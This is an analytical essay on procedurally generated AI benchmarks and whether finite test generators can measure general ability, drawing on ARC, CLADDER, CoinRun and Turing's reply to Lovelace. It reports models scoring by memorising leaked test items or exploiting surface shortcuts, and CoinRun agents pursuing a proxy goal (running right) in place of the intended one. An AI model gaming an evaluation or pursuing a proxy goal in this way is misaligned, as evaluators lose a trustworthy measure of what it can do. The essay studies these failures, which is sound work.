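# The regress argument that every test generator has a finite description

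## Test generators and why they were proposed

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by giving it a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For most benchmarks, somebody writes and publishes a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and everyone afterwards reports scores on those same questions. A test generator is a computer program that produces the tasks on demand, so that each evaluation can use tasks nobody has seen. Many benchmark designers now propose generators as the solution to AI models memorising or outgrowing tests. According to the regress argument, this solution is limited because any generator is a program of finite length and its designers settled every line of it, so it can only produce tasks from a family they fixed in advance. A second program that improves the generator also has a finite length, so the same objection applies to it.

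### How a fixed test loses its value

Language models are trained on text from the web, which includes published test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has trained on a test. The experimenters took base models, which are trained only to continue text, showed each one a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The experimenters counted only complete matches of question, options and answer. By that measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, along with the reference solutions. One reproduced problem kept the original misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. This copying is hard to explain unless the models were trained on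 the test. When the experimenters marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over twenty benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of four models to last. The size of the fall is only a rough guide, because a model might be able to solve a question it has also memorised, and the check can miss leaks.

A system with web access may not even need the training data. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that such a system can look up instructions, answers or near-copies of a task during the test.

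Developers can also raise a score without using the test questions. They can train on their own questions of the same type, adjust to the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes this practice from leakage and repeats an experiment that reveals it. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions; Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some alterations may have made a task harder, which would explain part of the drop, but some were as slight as requiring lowercase filenames.

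Models also reach a test's ceiling quickly, and once the leading systems all score alike, nobody can use the test to tell which is better. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The best scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 35% to 95% within three years, and those on SWE-bench, where the task is to repair faults in real software, rose from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months.

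In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often this happens. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected in that gap. In 29 of the 60, the gap was less than about six tenths of its standard error, which they class as high or very high saturation. The count depends on a generous allowance for noise, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they changed the allowance, most benchmarks moved to a different category, though the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether it helps. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the measure assumes less noise when there are more questions. This still suggests an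 advantage of generators, which can easily supply thousands of questions.

### From seed to task

A test generator is a program that turns random bits, and sometimes a record of past results, into test tasks and a way of scoring them. The seed is the string of random bits that selects one task. The same seed gives the same task each time, and a new seed usually gives a new task. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) write this as two functions. G takes a group of settings (such as the length of a list) and a seed, and returns a problem. V takes the problem and a proposed solution, and returns 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong.

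The scoring half takes some ingenuity, because a program that invents questions also has to know the answers. Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A2utoLPBench*, solve this by working backwards. Their tasks are linear programs: make some total as large as possible while keeping within several limits. The generator chooses the answer first and then builds a problem around it. Suppose the answer is to be x = 2, y = 3. Choose two left-hand sides, x + y and 2x + y, and set each limit at the value it takes at the chosen point:

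- x + y ≤ 5
- 2x + y ≤ 7

Adding the two lines gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and the generator makes 3x + 2y the total to maximise. The chosen point is the best possible because it reaches 12, and no permitted point can exceed 12. In general, the generator picks a point x, a table of coefficients A and a list of positive weights λ, then sets the limits to b = Ax and the objective to c = Aᵀλ. Multiplying each line by its weight and adding the results proves the answer in the same way. A language model then writes a word problem with these numbers, and a program checks that every coefficient appears in the text.

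A simpler generator makes mazes. It lays out a grid 5 to 20 squares wide and 5 to 20 squares high, turns squares into walls at one of ten densities, and uses a 32-bit seed to choose which squares. The exit is always in the bottom right corner. To score an answer, the program follows the proposed route square by square and checks that it crosses no wall and ends at the exit. The 16 widths, 16 heights, 10 densities and 2³² seeds give 10 × 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹³. The program can be about 8,000 bits long, or a thousand characters of code.

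The range of a generator is the set of all tasks it can produce. The maze program's range holds at most 1.1 × 10¹³ mazes, because different seeds can produce the same maze. For example, a 5 by 5 grid has 25 squares and so at most 2²⁵ (about 34 million) patterns of wall and floor, while the seed can take 4.3 billion values, so mazes of that size must repeat many times. A count of settings and seeds therefore gives only an upper limit on the range, and a benchmark advertised as having a very large number of tasks may have far fewer distinct ones.

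A generator's distribution is how often it produces each task, which is separate from its range. Suppose a second maze program has the same range as the first but makes a 20 by 20 grid only once in a million runs. A tester who draws 500 mazes from it will almost certainly see none of that size, so the score will not measure performance on large mazes, even though the range contains billions of them.

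The mazes form what is known as a parametric family, a set of tasks that differ only in the values of a fixed list of settings. Families of this kind grow very fast by combination. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present DiscoGen, a generator whose tasks ask an AI system to invent a piece of a machine-learning method, such as a loss function (the formula that tells a model how wrong it is). A small configuration file specifies each task. It names the field of machine learning, the parts of the code that the system may rewrite, the datasets for developing the new method and the datasets for testing it, and a few further options. With m rewritable parts, d datasets and b software variants, a field contains

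N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

tasks. The 2 and the 3 count ways of starting the task and ways of judging the result. The factor 2ᵐ − 1 counts the choices of parts to rewrite, with at least one chosen. In the last factor each dataset goes to development, to testing or to neither, and both groups need at least one member. Six parts, four datasets and one variant give 18,900 tasks. Add six more datasets and the figure is about 21.5 million, every one of them assembled from the same six parts and ten datasets. Across its fields, DiscoGen reaches billions.

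Generators come in three kinds. A fixed generator, like the maze program, runs the same way whatever the tested system does. An adaptive generator chooses its next task based on how the system did on earlier ones. POET, for example, evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that must cross them. The third kind is a program that writes generators. In *A2RBench* (2026), a language model writes an abstract rule and its inverse, code checks that applying one after the other restores the original input, and the pipeline expands each rule that passes into many puzzles.

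### What the designers claim

Some papers claim that their generators can produce unlimited problems. Ren and colleagues list the number of problems in their benchmark as ∞, compared with 287 in an older, hand-written collection. Yang and colleagues built generators for 25 classic problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, such as finding a short route through many cities, and say that these can produce any number of instances at any level of complexity. Srivastava and colleagues describe their supply of novel problems as unbounded, though the figure they give is more than 10¹⁵ for each of their 44 tasks.

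The boldest claim made for test generators is that they need no secrecy. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generates logic puzzles, hides them among invented letters, receipts and logbook notes, and includes a machine proof that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The program and its seeds are public, which Eisner considers harmless: "Nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed." This seems right about the answers, since someone who has memorised every published puzzle still doesn't have the answer to the next one. But the claim is too strong for the generator itself, which always combines six kinds of constraint and places them in one of five settings, such as a hotel or a theatre. Eisner acknowledges among the paper's limitations that a model could learn the pattern the constraints follow, so a laboratory that trained on the generator could fit its model to the puzzles' surface.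 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, raised a related objection to generated tests in 2019.

Ren and colleagues are more careful. They guarantee that a batch generated from seeds chosen after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Because their generator is public and a given seed yields the same linear program for everybody, this guarantee holds only if nobody ran those seeds earlier and posted the results. That condition is easy to meet when there are enough seeds to choose from.

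Fresh seeds also let testers check for memorisation. *QEncodeBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can translate ordinary computing problems into quantum circuits, compares scores on its frozen set of problems with scores on 126 new ones from unused seeds. A model that had memorised the frozen set should do worse on the new problems. Without extended reasoning, the score was 10.0% on the frozen set and 9.5% on the new one; with it, the scores were 45.4% and 52.4%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so there is no sign of memorisation, at least in a sample this small. But the same program generates both sets, so a model that had learned the program's patterns would do equally well on each, and the comparison would not detect it.

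Whether such familiarity is a fault depends on what the tester wants to know. Srivastava and colleagues say that their protection covers only the memorising of exact problems, and that their benchmark should measure general methods learned from similar problems. That is surely right for sorting a list or adding a column of numbers, but less obviously so when someone takes a score on mazes as a sign that a system can solve unfamiliar problems in general.

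### The length of a description

The regress argument relies on generators being finite programs, so it needs a measure of how much a finite program contains. The usual measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The program runs on a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. An ordinary laptop would be one if its memory were unlimited. The chosen machine or programming language is called the reference machine. Switching to another one changes description lengths by at most a bounded amount. For example, a program in another language can produce the same object as a Python program by including a Python interpreter, whose length does not depend on the object.

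An 18-character Python program, print("01"*500000), produces a string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1. If a string of the same length records tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs of under n − 20 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

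The mazes look as random as the coin tosses, but they have a short description, as the alternating digits do. A list of all 10 × 2⁴⁰ mazes, with one bit for each square, would fill about 215 terabytes. But a few extra lines would make the maze program run through every setting and seed and print the whole list, so the list's description length is little more than 8,000 bits. A record of a million coin tosses needs about 125 times as many bits.

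A solver that attempted one maze every second would need about 350,000 years to finish the list, and the exit would be in the bottom right corner of every maze. Is a test with that many mazes open, meaning that it can keep presenting a solver with things the test's designers never settled, or is it a very large closed test?

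## The regress argument and the objection that it proves too much

The clearest published argument for calling such a test closed is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles made of small coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People made most of the puzzles by hand, and Chollet explained why he preferred this to writing a generator.

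### Chollet's master program

Chollet compared ARC with the C-test, an intelligence test that José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado based on the theory of description length in 1998. He considered it a weakness that a single program generates the C-test's tasks. He argued that anyone who reverse-engineered this "master" program could solve every task, and that the program would presumably be simple, "since it had to be written down by the test developer". Later in the paper he added that a static master program limits how diverse and complex the tasks can be.

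The ceiling and the reverse-engineering are separate faults. A ceiling limits the test even if every developer is honest and has never seen the program, whereas reverse-engineering requires somebody to work the program out. His criticism of the C-test is about reverse-engineering, and it is weaker than it looks. He gives no case of anybody having reverse-engineered the C-test, and a program that somebody wrote down isn't necessarily simple, since programmers have written operating systems.

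Chollet cared about reverse-engineering because he wanted a test to measure developer-aware generalization, which is the ability to handle situations that are new to both a system and its developers. System-centric generalization requires only that the situations be new to the system. For example, in the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. A puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had already solved that type of puzzle and put his solution into the code. Chollet says that in such cases the developers are solving the test.

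He made the same complaint about two benchmarks that already used generators, CoinRun and Obstacle Tower. Both test whether a system can play video game levels it has not seen before, and a program generates the levels. Developers also have the program, so they can produce as many practice levels as they like. Chollet therefore recommended that benchmarks avoid any task for which people can generate new data at will, a feature that designers of generators advertise. His criticism applies easily to the maze program, because a developer who reads its thousand characters can add a textbook route-finding procedure to the system, which will then solve all 1.1 × 10¹³ mazes.

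Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, reached a similar view by thinking about training. They call a simulator in which AI systems learn by trial and error static if the list of things that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. Examples include an Atari game that starts identically every time and NetHack, a dungeon game with a fixed set of configuration values that can change from one game to the next. A static simulator may cover a vast number of tasks, but it offers experience only of the domain its designers meant it to simulate, and a system that trains in it will eventually stop improving. Choosing the tasks more cleverly does not help because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it changes only the order and frequency with which the system meets things the simulator could already produce.

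Their point about training needs some adjustment before it applies to testing. A driving examiner takes a learner down a handful of streets, far too few to learn on, but the result is still evidence of how the learner would drive on other streets, provided the learner has not rehearsed the route. Likewise, a generator can be too narrow to train a general system and still be good enough to test one, if no one has used it for practice.

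### The argument in five steps

No single source sets out the whole regress argument. Put together from these writers, it runs as follows:

1. A test generator is a program, so it has a finite description, and its designers settled every line of it.
2. Apart from the seed, everything in a task comes from this description, so the tasks share whatever structure the designers wrote into it.
3. A system, or the people who develop it, can learn that structure by reading the program or by studying enough of its tasks.
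4. A high score then shows that the system has mastered this family of tasks, and is not evidence that it can do anything else.
5. Any procedure that alters the generator is itself a finite program, so the same reasoning applies to the procedure and the generator taken together.

Chollet supplies the claims that designers wrote the program down and that others can learn it, as well as the conclusion about scores. Jiang and colleagues supply the claim that the tasks stay within a domain fixed in advance. They also come close to the language of description length in their conclusion, where they complain that most advances in machine learning have relied on static datasets or on "algorithmically generated data of limited description length".

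The last step, which gives the argument its name, is a reconstruction. Chollet comes close to it when he proposes a generator that keeps learning and adds that it should draw on an external source such as the real world, which he would hardly need if he thought learning alone could remove the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, propose a search through the space of all possible environments, run by a large generative model with human help, and treat this search as the way to get beyond a static simulator.

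Suppose one program improves a test generator and a second program improves the first. A programmer can put all three into one file, and that file is a finite program. Adding a fourth program makes the file longer, but it is still finite. The argument therefore doesn't need an endless series of programs, although the word "regress" suggests one.

### A generator that gave its answers away

The claims that systems can learn a generator's structure, and that their scores then mean little, are partly empirical. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* using CLADDER, a 2023 generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which factors influence which others, gives probabilities that include the chance of X with and without Y, and asks whether doing Y would raise the chance of X.

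A solver can answer many of these questions just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. It can ignore the rest, even though some questions supply as many as seven probabilities. Comparing the first two is the correct method when no other factor influences both X and Y. A solver has to read the description of the causal structure to know whether that is so, but this shortcut works without reading it.

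Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text. Its accuracy averaged 87% across the ten question types, about the same as current language models, and reached 100% on one type. They also tested four open language models that had probably never seen CLADDER. These scored between 52% and 64% at first, where guessing would give about 50%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 example questions and above 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which would be odd if the models were learning to reason about causes.

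Leading commercial models appear to use similar shortcuts. When the experimenters deleted the background and the causal structure from the questions, the accuracy of five such models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that scored highly on CLADDER also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a causal reasoning test with similar wording. CounterBench might be harder, and nobody outside the companies can check whether their models trained on CLADDER questions. The deletions are stronger evidence, because the models still gave the expected answers to questions that no longer contained the information needed to work them out.

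Fresh seeds didn't prevent this, because every seed produced questions with the same patterns. CLADDER's designers wrote the whole program and checked for a problem of this kind, but they still didn't know about a pattern that a random forest could pick up. In their check, they replaced the nouns in the questions with nonsense words and found that the models did about as well as before. Another group compared several benchmarks and judged CLADDER among the least open to tricks specific to the generator.

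Chollet's claim that reverse-engineering the master program would be enough to solve all its tasks is nevertheless too strong. A generator could pick two random 300-digit primes, multiply them, and set the task of factoring the product. Anyone can read this program, which is only a few lines long, but no published method can factor such numbers in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The generator has the answer only because it started with the factors. Moffitt (2025) describes a milder version of this asymmetry in *ARC-GEN*. He wrote generators for 400 ARC puzzles and found that most were easier to write than a program that solves the puzzle, because a generator can draw the finished grid and then hide part of it.

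The factoring test would still be a poor test of general ability, even though it is extremely hard. A system that passed would have a very good factoring method or a very large computer, but it might be hopeless at everything else.

### What follows from the steps

People can draw three different conclusions from this argument, and it is easy to run them together:

- Range: some tasks can never appear.
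- Information: no structure appears that was not already in the program.
- Measurement: a high score is no evidence of general ability.

The conclusion about range does not follow from the generator's being finite, because whether a task is missing depends on what the code does, not just on its length. The maze program never puts the exit in the top left corner because its designers wrote a line that puts it in the bottom right. If they removed the limit of 20 squares and gave the program unlimited random bits, it could make infinitely many mazes, but the exit would still be in the bottom right. A short program does not have to leave anything out, since a finite program can list every program that anybody could write.

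The conclusion about information is true in one sense. The program and the seed are enough to rebuild the task exactly, and because the seed is random, any regularity in the tasks comes from the program, apart from coincidence. But a program can contain structure the way the rules of chess contain openings and endgames, which players have spent centuries working out from rules that fit on a page. The rules already determined what the players found, so by that standard none of it was new, but that standard has little to do with what a player finds difficult.

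How well a test measures generalization depends more on what the system and its developers have already seen than on how many different tasks the test can produce. ARC includes 200 private puzzles that Chollet kept back from developers. As a generator, this set has a range of only 200, but a good score on it is evidence of developer-aware generalization because neither the system nor its developers had seen the puzzles. By contrast, a generator that can produce every task a computer could pose, but almost always produces an addition sum, has the largest possible range, yet a score on it would mostly measure addition.

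A further mistake is to treat every generator with a finite description as a parametric family. The mazes are such a family, with their fixed list of settings, but many finite programs do not work this way. For example, a generator can make arithmetic problems by the rule that an expression is either a single digit or two expressions joined by + or × and enclosed in brackets. It can produce (3 + 4), then ((3 + 4) × 2), then expressions with hundreds of nested brackets. Each additional operation requires further choices, so no fixed list of settings covers every expression. A solver that can add and multiply will still get them all right, so going beyond parametric families does not by itself make a test less closed.

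The least restricted generators write tasks as programs in a general-purpose language. Jiang and colleagues contrast these with simulators that have adjustable settings. Tasks written as programs need not share a method of solution, but one could still call them a parametric family with one setting, the text of the program. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, observing that one could number every possible environment and combine them all into a single "universal" environment, so that exploring many environments is the same as exploring one very large one. This is sound, and it supports the last step of the regress argument, that a generator and whatever alters it form one system. But in this sense every set of tasks is a parametric family, including any set of questions a human examiner might write, so calling a generator parametric is no longer a criticism of it.

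### Lovelace's objection

The regress argument descends from a much older one. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, and added her own notes. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If machines cannot originate anything, a test generator cannot originate a task. Turing (1950) replied to her while discussing whether machines can think, and several of his replies are relevant to test generators.

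Turing argued that Lovelace had no reason to believe the Engine could originate anything, but that the evidence she had did not rule it out. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other machine of its general type. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too. He also said that people judge machines by the ones they have met, which had tiny memories and did one job each. Similar caution applies to drawing conclusions about all generators from maze programs.

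Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him frequently, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He expected critics to answer that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, but he said the same would be true of a surprise that came from a person or a book. He thought the claim rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that whoever learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

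This is a good reply to anyone who thinks designers must know everything about the tasks because they wrote the program, but it doesn't show that the tasks make a good test. People were also surprised to find that a random forest could answer CLADDER's questions.

Another of Turing's examples casts doubt on Chollet's assumption that a simple master program would be easy to recover. Turing had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a single new one. He was answering a different objection, about whether human behaviour follows laws. The example has less force when the designers publish the code, as Eisner did with EnigmaForge. It also doesn't help a test designer much, because everyone would fail a test of predicting those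 numbers.

Turing's discussion of learning machines comes closest to the regress. A machine that learns seems to change its own rules, but Turing raised the objection that the rules ought to describe how the machine will react whatever happens to it, so they can never change. He accepted this as "quite true", and explained that the rules that change during learning are less ambitious and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays nearly the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it.

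Turing thus accepted the premise of the regress argument but denied that much follows from it. We cannot tell how much can happen under the outermost rules just from knowing that they are fixed. This seems right, but the systems he compares receive material from outside, which a closed generator does not. A country's laws change because of wars, inventions and elections, which the Constitution does not supply, and Turing's learning machine has a human teacher who brings it new material. His reply shows that fixed rules can permit a great deal of change when something comes in from outside, but leaves open how much they permit when only random bits do.

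### Examiners, hand-made tests and the world

Turing responded to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles. The same question can be raised against the regress argument, because if having a finite description makes a source of tasks closed, then many other things are closed as well.

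Human examiners are an obvious case. Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favored the lower ones. These figures are guesses from 1950, but the argument only requires that the capacity be finite. An examiner who writes questions for forty years still does so with a finite brain. Genes, schooling and experience shaped that brain much as designers shape a program.

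Hand-made tests have finite descriptions too, and people have written one out for ARC's training set. Chollet made the puzzles by hand because he distrusted master programs, but there is now a public master program for the training set. Its 400 puzzles take up 1.44 megabytes, and Moffitt turned each of them into a short program. One puzzle shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a pale blue background, and the solver must give each rectangle a green border and colour the holes yellow. Moffitt's program for it is a few dozen lines long and takes the positions, sizes and colours of the boxes as settings. It picks these at random to make a new example, or reproduces the original grids exactly if given the right values. Moffitt checked that the original grids can be reproduced this way for all 400 puzzles.

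A defender of human examiners could say that they are not closed systems, since they read, travel and talk to people, and next year's questions may draw on something that has not happened yet. This is true, but the same argument then applies to the world they learn from. If physicists are right that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, any bounded part of the world also has a finite description. The argument would then be an objection to every possible test, so it would give no reason to prefer one test to another.

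The best reply is to stop objecting that the description is finite. A test's value depends on whether the developers know the description, and on how long it is. Nobody has the description of a human examiner, so no developer can run the examiner ten million times and train a system on the resulting questions. Developers can do this within an afternoon with the maze program or any other generator whose code is public.

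The rejoinder also explains why Moffitt's programs are less damaging to ARC than they first appear. He wrote them years after Chollet had published the puzzles, by studying each puzzle and working out its rule, so no developer could have used them in 2019. The programs can generate unlimited practice on those 400 rules, which were already public, but they cannot produce new rules. They therefore help very little with the private puzzles, except where a private puzzle resembles a public one.

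Length matters because a longer description generally takes more work to learn. The maze program is about 8,000 bits long. ARC's training set, at 1.44 megabytes, is about 11.5 million bits, roughly 1,400 times as long as the maze program, and even the lowest of Turing's figures for the brain is more than a million times as long. These are upper limits, not measurements, because the ARC file is uncompressed and much of what a brain stores has nothing to do with writing exam questions. But a thousandfold difference leaves plenty of room for error. Chollet relied on something like length when he defended the public part of ARC. He argued that its tasks are so varied that writing a separate solution for each would be an unattractive shortcut.

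A long description offers little protection once developers have it in a usable form. Moffitt's 400 programs are far longer than the maze program, but a developer can download them just as easily. Keeping the description secret is not reliable either, because somebody might work out the remaining tasks from those a tester has used.

This rejoinder saves the argument but weakens it, because it implies that a generator is not closed merely by being a program. A long, varied generator that its designers kept secret could test developer-aware generalization as well as a human examiner, and better than an examiner whose past tests are public. The rejoinder also implies that a hand-made test can lose its value in the same way. Chollet accepts this. He lists as one of ARC's weaknesses that its puzzles may overlap in their concepts, which could leave it open to shortcuts, and he admits that writing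 puzzles by hand is too laborious to provide the constant supply of new ones that his kind of test needs.

The last step of the regress argument also becomes much weaker. A program that improves a generator is still one more finite program, but this no longer shows that the improvement is worthless. Its value depends on whether the program and the generator together produce tasks whose structure the developers do not already know and cannot easily discover, and this could vary between programs.

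Secrecy is also a more serious drawback than it sounds. Eisner claimed that with public generators nothing needs to stay secret, but on the amended argument this is wrong for any test of generality, because the generator itself must be kept secret. Outsiders then cannot inspect it. Clarke and colleagues made their 9,866 questions by running CLADDER's public code with every combination of its options. If the designers had kept the code secret, anyone who suspected a flaw could have examined only the published samples.

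## What a fixed generator never varies

Keeping a generator secret stops developers from studying it, but some features still stay the same in every task it produces. A test can't show how a system copes with a change in those features, however many tasks the tester draws. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, one of the two video game benchmarks that Chollet criticised, although CoinRun began as a success for generators.

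### Seen and unseen levels

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers used to train and test their systems on the same game levels. To find out how much of the resulting skill came from memorizing those levels, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game whose levels are generated by a program. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. For each level, the generator randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

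The experimenters trained agents, as the field calls systems that act in an environment, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They gave one further agent an unlimited supply. All of them practised for the same number of time steps and then played new levels from the same generator. These are the percentages of levels in which agents got the coin, for the better of the two neural networks in the main comparison:

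| Levels used in training | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 500 levels, an agent reached the coin in 99% of those levels but missed it in about a fifth of new ones. A tester who reused the training levels would not have noticed the problem. Agents needed far more training levels to handle new mazes. Those trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and the two rates became equal only at about 128,000 training mazes.

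*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) followed with Procgen, a suite of 16 games that each have a level generator. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels as well as old ones. In another experiment, agents met the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing one. They seemed to make good progress, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

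A fixed generator can expose an agent that has memorised particular levels, which a fixed list of levels can't do. A high score on new levels shows that the agent can play the game as the generator makes it. The Procgen paper says that to master a game, an agent has to cope with everything the game's generator varies. In CoinRun, the generator varies the platforms, the crates and the obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right.

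### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end of the level, beside a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere the player could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and the agents had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin.

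The experimenters checked this interpretation by making the wall at the end permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. So reaching the wall where the coin had always been was not the agents' goal either.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the main experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but the coin often lies on the way to the end. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may just come from being better at avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

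The fault was easy to correct once somebody knew about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it, and more randomisation helped further. The network was clearly able to learn that the coin was the goal, but the original levels didn't require it to.

The same problem can arise outside video games. Suppose a feature has the same value in every task a generator can produce, and two solvers behave identically whenever it has that value. They will get the same score on any sample of tasks, even if one of them fails completely when the feature changes. A larger sample makes the score more precise but cannot separate the solvers. If the feature varies even occasionally, a large sample will probably include tasks that can. For example, if the coin is moved in 2% of levels, the chance that a sample of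 500 levels contains no moved coin is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

A rare variation can still be hard to detect in the overall score. If an agent gets the coin in 98% of ordinary levels and 59% of levels with a moved coin, and 2% of the test levels have a moved coin, its overall score falls by only 0.78 percentage points. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change what agents learned, but a tester would have to score the moved-coin levels separately to notice the problem.

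Work by Armstrong and colleagues also suggests that little information was missing. They let their program, ACE, explore 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards. It came up with two goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, that fitted the training levels equally well. A person could then select the goal by choosing between two pictures, which is one bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. ACE is a proprietary product of Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, so outsiders can't easily check this figure. In any case, somebody had to move the coin before ACE could separate the two goals.

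### The maze exit

The maze program always puts the exit in the bottom right corner, so a solver that can only find routes to that corner would get the same full marks as one that can find exits anywhere.

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse looks for cheese placed at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, and trained an agent on these mazes. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner. These agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large. A little variation helped less here than in CoinRun, perhaps because the cheese never appeared in the rest of the maze, whereas the 2% of coins that were moved in CoinRun could be anywhere.

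The maze program's designers could add a line of code that picks the exit at random. Every maze would still be flat, with one exit and walls that don't move. More code could vary these features too, but only after somebody had thought of varying them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, regard this as a core difficulty. They found that more varied training levels fixed the fault in CoinRun, but they doubt that designers can anticipate every kind of variation that will matter. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant may have learned to book restaurants, and it would keep doing so during the pandemic, when the user wanted a video call. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic among the conditions varied in training.

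Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers built many of the known examples on purpose, so the examples are weak evidence that the problem is common. They suggest measuring what fraction of constant features would cause a failure if they changed. Without that measurement, a tester who finds a constant feature in a generator knows that the scores don't measure the effect of changing it, but not whether changing it would cause a failure.

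### Recovering generators from hand-made puzzles

Anyone who writes a generator has to decide what to vary. Several people have written generators for the same ARC puzzles, and they didn't all choose to vary the same things.

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes RE-ARC, a collection of generators, one for each of the corpus's 400 training puzzles. The median generator is 40 lines long, and each can make at least 10,000 different examples. Hodel tried to lift every restriction that a puzzle's rule didn't seem to need, such as a constant number of objects or a constant grid size. He also wrote a program to solve each puzzle, and kept a generated example only if that program's answer matched the generator's.

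Moffitt's 400 programs, which came a year later, stay much closer to the originals. For the puzzle with the pink rectangles, his program always draws them in pink, and normally draws three on a 15 by 15 grid. Hodel's generator varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the grid size. Chollet's few examples are consistent with both versions, so they don't show which features belong to the rule and which just happened to stay the same. Hodel says that the true rule of a puzzle is not well defined.

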